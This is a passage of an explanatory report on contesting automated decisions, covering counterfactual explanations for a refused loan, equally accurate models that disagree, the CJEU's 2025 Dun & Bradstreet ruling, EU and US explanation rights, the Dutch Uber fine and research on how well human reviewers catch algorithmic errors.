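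If she got a raise to €32,000 after the refusal, the bank had the right figure when it decided, and her recourse is to apply again.

In this case the explanation could help her find the mistake, because she would notice that she already earned more than €31,000. But that would be luck, because the bank could equally have told her that she would have got the loan by borrowing €2,000 less, and she would have learned nothing about the wrong income. Huang and Grote make the same point about Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They recommend asking applicants to confirm that their records are correct.

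Asking applicants to confirm their data costs a bank little and would catch many errors, though not all, as Huang and Grote suggest. Robodebt calculated false debts from correct annual incomes, so a bank should also show applicants the figures it calculates from the data they confirm.

### Equally accurate models disagree about her

Suppose that €28,000 is correct. The bank's staff made many choices when they built the model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall. Five such models, including the one in use, give her scores of 0.76, 0.83, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.86. Three would approve her and two would refuse. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

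Some of these models must be wrong about her, whatever decision her data warrant. Two are wrong if she should get the loan and three if she should not, so at least 40% misjudge her data. In general, if a share *a* of the models would approve someone, the share that is wrong is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same formula, applied to all the models the bank's process could have produced, gives a minimum probability that a randomly chosen one misjudges her data, provided the data are correct.

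Five models give a rough estimate of that minimum, and the estimate tends to be too low. If all the possible models split evenly, the true minimum would be 50%, but an estimate from five models can't exceed 40%.

The bank has less of an obligation here than it did with the wrong income. The 40% describes a model chosen at random before anyone knows its answer, so it is not the probability that this particular refusal is wrong. If p really is 0.76, the refusal is correct however many other models disagree. The figure would also be 40% for an approved applicant with the same five scores, and few people would think the bank had to take back her loan.

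She has a better argument based on the bank's own costs. If the bank has no reason to trust one model more than the others, it could reasonably use their average estimate of her chance of repaying, which is 0.816. If a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1 and a default as a loss of 4, the bank should lend to her by its own standards, because it can expect to gain 0.08 with that estimate. With an estimate of 0.76, it would expect to lose 0.20.

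But five models are too few to rely on. If the last had scored her at 0.77 instead of 0.86, the average would be 0.798 and three of the five would refuse her. The bank would need to draw many more models at random, without looking at her data. Otherwise either side could pick the models that favored it.

The bank might also have a good reason to prefer its own model, for instance if it does better with applicants who have short credit records. Models will often disagree about people near the threshold, and lending to all of these people would in effect lower the threshold. The bank could more reasonably average the models for everyone, or have a person look more closely at the cases where they disagree. Agreement between models proves little by itself, because models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

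### Her aunt will guarantee the loan

For the third kind of evidence, suppose the bank has made no mistake about her data and p is 0.76. When she applied, her aunt, who has substantial savings, had already agreed to repay the loan if she couldn't. The model has no input for guarantors. If the bank took the aunt into account, it would put the chance of getting its money back at 0.97.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. The applicant accepts that the bank read its data correctly but objects that it considered too little. The researchers rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence.

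The bank should accept the guarantee and lend if it is only trying to predict whether it will get its money back, but the aunt's savings are irrelevant if it is trying to predict whether the applicant can afford the repayments alone. The applicant can't tell from the figure of €31,000 which of these the bank is trying to predict.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that using more evidence never leads to more wrong decisions on average, if the estimates are accurate. This holds when the bank requires a 0.50 chance of repayment, but can fail when it requires 0.80. Suppose a bank with the 0.80 threshold can't distinguish between 200 applicants, whose average chance of repaying is 0.85. It lends to everyone, and 30 default. It then learns that 100 of them have guarantors and a 0.95 chance of repaying, while the other 100 have a 0.75 chance. Now it lends only to the first group, of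 whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80.

The bank is still better off. If a default counts as 4 and a lost customer as 1, its errors add up to 120 before and 95 after. So the bank has its own reason to consider the aunt, but applicants as a group can't assume that a bank with more information will wrongly refuse fewer of them.

The proof also assumes that the bank learns the new fact about everybody, but people who appeal choose what to send. An applicant with a guarantor and an unrecorded debt will probably mention only the guarantor, so the bank can fairly ask questions before it reverses a refusal. The bank also has no model for weighing such facts, so it and the applicant will have to negotiate.

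All of this costs money, and letting people test the model might expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank that can't help people contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate them. They add that European law arguably already gives people rights to this evidence. But people can use the three kinds of evidence only to hold the bank to its own standards. Someone who thinks that 0.80 is too strict, or that the repayment data reflect past discrimination, needs a different argument.

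### Letting her question the model

Discrimination is one of the faults that Huang and Grote consider, using the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had bipolar disorder, which had not caused complaints in his earlier jobs. To contest the rejections, he needed to know whether he would have got an interview with a better test result. But an employer could have told him instead, perhaps just as truthfully, that he would have got one with more experience.

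Listing every counterfactual explanation would prevent such selective answers, but is impractical. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a candidate would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different, but not if both had been. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactual explanations also reveal little when a generally reliable model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation is accurate and the pattern is generally sound. His diagnosis is overruling evidence, much like the aunt's guarantee, but he needs some medical knowledge to see why the pattern doesn't apply to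 him.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The loan applicant could ask what her score would be with an income of €32,000, with a different postcode, or as a man. The bank would no longer choose which true statement she heard. If changing only her sex led to approval, they think this should be enough for her to contest the refusal, even if sex was not the main reason for it.

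The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information. To help people choose their questions well, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the model and earlier disputes. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis, for instance, could suggest asking about the personality test. Huang and Grote admit that this is expensive, and that knowledge of how a model works may mostly benefit privileged people who are already good at gaming such systems.

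The applicant could ask any number of questions and still miss some faults. She can't test the effect of a guarantor if the model has no input for one, and she can't find out what result the bank's other models would have given. If changing the sex on her application makes no difference, the model might still be using a stand-in for it, such as years of part-time work. So answers that reveal no fault would not prove that the refusal was fair.

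### Does the bank owe her an explanation?

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations because they need them to plan and to speak for themselves. An interest supports such a right only if it is weighty, explanations are necessary to protect it, and providing them is not too burdensome. On this view, people are mainly owed an account of the rules, which they need both to plan and to object. Planning also requires knowing what generally helps people satisfy the rules, and objecting requires knowing the reasons for them.

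The bank might tell the applicant that it counts income because people with more money to spare are more likely to repay, and that it sets a high threshold because defaults are expensive. The €31,000 figure describes what would have changed the model's output, whereas Vredenburgh wants people to know what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh argues that without the employer's reasons for using a test, most people would be unlikely to realise that there was anything to object to. She is answering the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. Behm never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, used the "red" result to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a parent with that training. She would also give people free access to experts and advocates.

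Vredenburgh asks only for a general description of the rules, which keeps costs down because a bank can write it once for all its applicants. Her example is Robodebt, where publicity about the averaging method allowed people to correct their debts without a detailed account of their own cases. That worked because the fault was in the rule. When the fault is in an applicant's file, the applicant could understand the bank's rules perfectly and never discover that it had recorded the wrong income. Applicants' need to speak for themselves therefore also supports a right to see their own records.

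*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) raises three objections. The first is that with complex systems it may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference. This is not very persuasive for the loan, because the bank could find the €31,000 figure by changing the income and rerunning the model.

The second is that people sometimes need a reason, and a machine has none. In Taylor's example, a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of long-term loan history counted against her. A loan history might matter because it shows that someone borrows responsibly, or only because well-off people are more likely to have one, which seems less fair. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. But the applicant can ask the bank. Somebody there decided to use loan history and should be able to say why. Taylor accepts that a system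 may reflect its owner's reasons, but replies that owners usually hide those reasons. That seems to me a better argument for making owners disclose them than for giving up on explanations.

The third objection is that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone expected of bank managers. Vredenburgh answers that many institutions already have to give reasons. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

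Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their results, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. This approach exposed the hospital algorithm, but it would do little for one applicant whose income was recorded wrongly, since a few errors like that among thousands of decisions would hardly change the averages. A bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid the loan. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on results would protect individuals' ability to pursue their goals.

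Karlan and Kugelberg accept in *No right to an explanation* that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. The loan example partly supports their view. To overturn her refusal, the applicant needed to see her record, test the model, compare it with others or tell the bank about her aunt. The bank could have allowed all of this without mentioning €31,000.

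However, she has to know what to look for. If nobody tells her that the model ignores guarantors, she has no reason to mention hers. We also can't easily tell how rare such cases are, because people who get no explanation often don't discover the error. Even if just one refusal in 200 contains a mistake that only an explanation would expose, a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year without explaining why leaves 500 of them without a remedy.

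Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, which counts heavily against using opaque ones. On this view, the bank might wrong the applicant by relying on a score without knowing whether it takes proper account of her circumstances, even if she never plans to appeal or to borrow again. That wrong is harder to explain with Vredenburgh's argument, which depends on what people can do with an explanation.

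But duties of consideration may not be enough to protect her. A bank could study its model carefully, conclude that it had considered her properly, and send her a letter containing only the word "refused". If the bank had her income wrong, she would have no way to find out.

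## What European law makes companies explain: the Dun & Bradstreet case

If a computer rejects someone's application to a bank in the European Union, the bank must by law explain how the decision was made if the applicant asks. For years it was unclear how much the bank had to explain. The EU's highest court settled much of that question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

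### Five years over a phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a new or extended contract. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information.

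Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand where the score came from. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, and when the council replied that the company had already done its duty, she sued again.

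The Vienna court that heard this second case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK false information. The score the company sent her showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The contradiction helped her, because she would have had no obvious reason to doubt an invented low score that matched the refusal.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information the company owed CK. The expert listed the data about her behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted her to be able to check all this against other people's results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the Advocate General's opinion advising the CJEU, reports that this meant at least 25 comparable cases, with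 the names left in.

In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this CK could demand. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, five years and four months after she had won in Austria. The ruling did not end her case. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

### What the company has to explain

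In the GDPR, a right to an explanation of a decision appears only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that set out a law's purpose. Recitals aren't binding, so scholars disagreed about whether the right existed. The GDPR's binding articles do give people the right to state their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and the CJEU reasoned that people can't do this properly without understanding why the decision was made. It therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the system works and the result it produced for the person.

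A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this concisely and in plain language, however complicated its system is.

The word "actually" means that the law requires a faithful explanation. A plausible but inaccurate one would break the rule even if it satisfied her.

Sending her the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation is also not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose that a credit agency averages three factors, each scored from 0 to 100, and that a phone company requires an average of 55. A customer scores 70 for her age, 20 for her address and 60 for how long she has lived there, which gives her 50. She learns almost nothing from the true statement "We weight all factors equally", and no more from the formula, (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3. She learns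 something useful when the agency says that it used her age, address and length of residence, and that her address pulled her below the required average. She can then object that the agency has the wrong address, or that it never looked at whether she pays her bills.

The expert in Vienna thought CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and knew how the company turned her data into values. With both, an adviser could recalculate her score and check it against the company's. The CJEU ruled that a company can't send a formula instead of an explanation, but left open whether someone might also need to see the formula.

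The CJEU also described counterfactual explanations, though not by that name. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the customer would have passed if her address had scored 35. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, says every explanation must contain such a statement, but the judgment only permits it. The court was probably wise not to require it, since such a statement can be true whether or not the decision was a mistake.

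### Who checks that the explanation is true

Dun & Bradstreet's account of CK's credit contradicted the refusal she received. The CJEU ruled that if the company had never shown her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her personal data. If that profile differed from the score the company had sent her, the company also had to explain why.

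The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to verify for herself that the explanation matched the decision. She can check her own data, because the GDPR gives her a copy. But to test the explanation, she might need details that the company regards as trade secrets, or the 25 other people's files, which contain their private data.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that calls its method secret must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

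A court with the formula and the comparison files could check whether Dun & Bradstreet had told CK the truth, which she could hardly have done alone. But as the Vienna court warned, she may have to argue her case without seeing the material used to decide it. She also depends on the authority having the time and skill to examine a scoring system in a dispute over a small phone bill.

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough. It said companies had to address the individual's own case in their answer and could be fined if they didn't.

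In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the CJEU had already held that an agency makes an automated decision itself when it calculates a score that another company relies on heavily. An agency like Dun & Bradstreet therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by saying that the phone operator made the decision.

### Three European rights compared

Two newer EU laws, the AI Act and the new Consumer Credit Directive, also give people a right to an explanation. EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) observed in *How should AI decisions be explained?* that debate had centred on the AI Act, while other areas of law seemed underexplored.

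| | What triggers the right | What the person can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision made solely by automated means that has legal or similarly serious effects | Her data and the procedure and principles actually applied; usually also human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A check of her ability to repay consumer credit that involves automated processing of her data | A clear explanation of the check, including its logic and its effect on the decision; a chance to give her view; a review | From 20 November 2026 |
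| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, probably from 2 December 2027 |

Older guides, such as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, give 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, has since moved the rules for the high-risk systems concerned to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only decisions based on those systems, so it probably won't have much practical effect before then.

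What triggers each law's right to an explanation matters more than how the right is worded. Suppose a woman applies for a phone contract, a loan and a job, and a score counts against her each time. The phone company refuses everyone below a certain score, so the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation. At the bank, a loan officer looks at the score and her payslips before deciding. If the officer really weighs the evidence, the GDPR's right may not apply, but the directive's does, because the bank's check *involved* automated processing. If the employer's recruiter reads an AI system's ranking but makes up his own mind, she may have no right to an explanation under any of the three laws until December 2027.

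The GDPR requires an explanation only for solely automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to involve a human. How much that human must do is a separate legal question. The newer laws are better designed in this respect because they give people an explanation even when a human made the final decision, so a company gains less by adding a human who decides in name only.

How the laws fit together is less clear. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, where the directive applies instead. *Déjà vu?*, which compares Article 86 with the GDPR, finds that the article adds protection despite the apparent overlap. These views are compatible, because Article 86 probably adds little for someone refused a loan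 but a good deal for someone refused a job by a recruiter who used an AI ranking.

A monthly phone contract like CK's is probably not consumer credit under the directive, since the customer pays for the service as she gets it, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

### Should the explanation be technical at all?

Even a company that wants to comply has to choose what kind of explanation to give. Górski thinks most technical explanations are useless to consumers. Methods designed for engineers produce statements such as "your age contributed 40% to the rejection", which customers can't easily interpret and which may not match what the model did. A company can send customers these numbers and meet the law's formal demands without helping them, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

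According to Górski, before the CJEU's ruling, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both held that a company only had to disclose how much each factor counts across all its cases. Such a list can mislead, because income might carry half the weight overall while a poor credit history decided this person's application. General weights alone are now hard to defend, because the CJEU's right to an explanation covers the result in the person's own case.

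Górski would require a justification instead. A judge who relies on an expert must still say why the expert's opinion supports the verdict. Similarly, a bank that relies on a score should state the facts and the legal and contractual rules, and explain how they justify the refusal.

Compare three replies to the same applicant:

- Technical: "Your debt ratio contributed 38% to the negative result."
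- Counterfactual: "We would have approved your application if you had asked for €2,000 less."
- Justification: "Your repayments would take 45% of your income. Our limit is 40% for all customers, because people above it often fall behind."

The third is the easiest to argue with. She can dispute the 45%, ask whether the bank has made exceptions, or object that 40% is too strict for someone with low rent, whereas the first gives her almost nothing to challenge.

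But the best reply to Górski is that the second also comes from a technical method, and anyone can understand it. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, suggests that counterfactual explanations might be useful along the lines of the CJEU's ruling, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, calls them a good method. Górski's evidence that people can't use technical explanations comes partly from studies of lawyers, who were unsure what to make of documents in which software had marked the important passages. Those studies are weak evidence about how people would handle an explanation like "€2,000 less".

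A justification like the third reply is accurate only if the bank really has a 40% limit. Many scoring models have no such limits. They combine dozens of inputs, so an applicant with a debt ratio of 45% might get the loan if her other data were different. A bank with a model like that could still write a persuasive letter about her debt ratio, but the letter would not describe the principles the bank had actually applied.

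Górski suggests that language models might one day draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. The rules would have to be very reliable, because a language model can cite an applicant's debts when something else determined the decision. For the justifications to be trustworthy, the bank must either decide by rules it can state or keep records that let someone check the stated reason against the model. Deciding by stated rules may be somewhat less accurate, but the applicant would at least know what she was disputing.

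### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty is narrower than the European ones, because it covers only credit and doesn't include a chance to respond or a human review. It is also simpler to use, because she doesn't have to find out how automated the decision was before she knows whether she has a right to reasons.

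On 12 May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, withdrew its circulars on how the duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The duty still stands, but lenders now have less official guidance on what counts as a specific reason when a model uses hundreds of inputs.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 goes further than the federal rules by requiring explanations of consequential decisions, not just of refused credit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could use it yet in early December 2026.

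### What people can do with these rights

These laws do little to promote satisfaction directly, which is a strength. The CJEU asks only whether a person can understand and challenge a decision. In the pension experiment, people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones, so a law that measured success by customers' satisfaction would let companies send empty explanations, or a flattering score like Dun & Bradstreet's.

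The American reasons are mainly useful for recourse. An applicant who learns that her card balance was too high knows what to work on, and she may also notice a mistake. The counterfactual statement that the CJEU permits works in much the same way. A company free to choose will probably prefer giving one to explaining its rules, because it gives the customer something to do and avoids a complaint.

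European law is meant to help people contest decisions, and the CJEU bases the whole right to an explanation on contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues think contestation matters at least as much, ethically and legally, as recourse (learning how to get a better decision next time). Computer scientists have given contestation much less attention, which the ruling should help to correct. The CJEU requires a company to show people at least which of their data it used, and advice on recourse alone does not do this.

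However, an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if there is a standard the decision might have broken. Suppose CK learns that her score is based on her age, sex and address. The GDPR lets her object, but apart from restricting sensitive data such as race and religion, it doesn't specify which facts a credit check may use. The Consumer Credit Directive is more useful because it requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A borrower who learned that she was rejected because of her address could argue that an address is not a financial circumstance, and the lender would have to respond.

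The European rights also depend on people asking. Someone like CK will ask, though she spent years trying to get an explanation even with a final court ruling in her favour. Most people turned down for a €10 contract will presumably try another operator instead, which may well buy its scores from the same agency. The Robodebt letters went to hundreds of thousands of people, and few of them complained. Requiring companies to send a short individual explanation with every automated refusal would reach people who don't know they can ask or who assume the fault is theirs. This would cost a company little if its system can already produce explanations on request.

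## The Uber fine and what a human reviewer has to do

An explanation gives an affected person something to dispute, but someone must still consider her objection and have the power to act on it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that software had cut drivers off from their work without any human involvement. Uber disputes this and has appealed. A company can avoid the same charge by having an employee check each decision, but research suggests that people who check algorithms often miss errors.

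### Cut off with nobody checking

The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, reports in its summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

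*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two examples of what counted as suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both depend on the driver's intentions, which software has to infer from his movements. If a driver takes a longer route because a bridge is closed, his route looks just like that of a driver who is padding the fare. To tell the difference, someone would have to look up the roadworks or ask him.

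In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Before ruling on the deactivations, it fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the European Union.

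CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding about human involvement to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority found no human review, so it did not have to decide how good a review must be. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

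Uber responded that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the authority's finding. The courts will have to settle that disagreement, and they had not issued a final judgment as of October 2026.

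The chance to dispute a suspension does not answer Verdier's objection, though. A driver who wins his dispute after five days has still lost five days' work. A company may have good reason to block a suspected fraudster at once, but wrongly suspended drivers lose income until the review ends.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The money does not go to the drivers, but Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

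In an earlier case, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court considered the staff's role little more than symbolic.

The Dutch authority has since tried to define a real review. Its draft guidance from March 2025 said that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The rules may become looser, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that a company could leave a decision to software even when a human could have made it.

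### Why reviewers miss errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that direct governments to involve people in algorithmic decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

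Many laws that restrict automated decisions let people request a human review afterwards. Green objects that people already harmed by a decision must then request the review themselves, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of this right.

Even a reviewer who looks at a case may agree with the machine without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Green cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

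American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. Detaining more people than an algorithm recommends may be justified, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, but the difference by race is much harder to defend.

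In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people improve an algorithm's predictions when free to change them. They borrowed a task from Dietvorst and colleagues, who had found that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust it. In 2021, they asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how 20 American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles.

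Of these participants, 108 had to submit the advice as it was, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The other 184 could adjust the advice, which raised that share by 7 percentage points. They were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The larger the error in the advice, the less likely they were to change it, and the changes they did make to badly wrong advice tended to be smaller.

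People left the worst advice alone, but they had little chance of recognising it. A pupil might look average on all nine facts but score at the 90th percentile. The model would predict the 50th, and so would almost anyone who saw the same profile. That advice would look sensible despite being off by 40 percentiles. Participants had no facts that the model lacked and never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been.

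An appeal can be quite different, because the affected person may bring facts the system never had. The driver knows the bridge was closed, and a refused borrower may have payslips showing that the bank recorded the wrong income. Sele and Chugunova's experiment is good evidence that people are poor at second-guessing a score from the data behind it, but much weaker evidence about whether they can use new evidence such as a payslip.

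Reviewers seem to have done better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help choose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied how the staff responded when the scores were wrong, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. They probably had an advantage over the students in Switzerland because they could also consider what the caller had reported.

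But a reviewer with more to consider also has more opportunity to act on prejudice. In one experiment, 904 people read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. The civil servants may have been unusually alert, because the repeat took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. None of this work found that people deferred more to algorithms than to human experts, which suggests that automation bias is not inevitable.

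### Warning reviewers about bias

Reviewers might do better if somebody told them how an algorithm is biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in parole. Each decided whether to release people described in profiles based on criminal records. They judged 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of the rounds varied between participants.

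The charts did not make people more accurate overall. Participants were right about 60% of the time in every round. The charts also did not clearly make people more independent, since agreement with the AI fell only from 58.9% to 56.6%, which could easily be chance. More encouragingly for fairness, the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI's recommendation and 11 with the charts.

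However, the rounds had different lengths, and short rounds produce large gaps by chance. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will show a gap of 25 points if they make one more mistake in one group than in the other. The gaps in the experiment were no bigger than the average gaps expected from an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time, which are about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

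Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different lengths had no significant effect. But the calculation above suggests that length could explain the whole improvement. An experiment with equally long rounds would show whether it does.

The share of decisions to deny parole that were correct did rise, from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the charts. This measure is unstable in short rounds too, because some participants may have denied parole only once or twice. The recommendations were also right only half the time, and the figures for bias came from a random number generator, so the experiment can't show how a reviewer would respond to an accurate warning about a real system.

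### Five things a reviewer needs

Green proposes relying less on individual reviewers. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the people checking it can do so effectively. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This could stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but it would not help a driver wrongly accused by a generally good system, who would still need somebody to look at his case.

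People who ask for a review also want more than a correct answer. Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that people considering how a lender should review a refusal preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Job seekers in the hiring experiment also chose a human. Taking part can both satisfy people and protect them, because it lets them add facts such as the closed bridge to the file. But a quick result is worth little if the reviewer reached it without reading anything.

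The research on reviewers and the failures in earlier cases suggest five requirements for a review that corrects errors. An outsider can look for signs that a requirement is not met, but any of these signs can be misleading.

#### Authority to reverse the decision

An employee who can only pass a driver's complaint back to the fraud department isn't reviewing the decision. The most obvious sign of this problem is that almost no decisions are reversed.

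*RisCanvi*, a tool that Catalonia uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, seems to fit that description. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the people who use it agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18 of every 100 prisoners it predicts will reoffend actually do. Suppose it assesses 1,000 prisoners and predicts that 100 of them will reoffend. Staff who agree with it 96.8% of the time would change 32 of the 1,000 assessments. Even if each change corrected a false alarm, 50 of the 82 false alarms would remain.

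Still, those staff may not be careless. If only 5% of the other prisoners reoffend, the tool has picked out a group with a much higher risk, and perhaps nothing in the files distinguishes the 18 from the 82. A low reversal rate can also mean that a system makes few mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 suspended drivers are innocent, a perfect reviewer reverses 2% of the suspensions, but if 200 are innocent, the same reversal rate leaves at least 180 of them suspended.

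The rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company knows roughly how many of its decisions are wrong. To estimate this, it could investigate a random sample thoroughly, or slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. A high rate doesn't guarantee quality either, as with the American judges, who often overruled their algorithms.

#### Time to look at the case

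*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice. A reviewer who has to clear 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including any time spent reading what the driver wrote.

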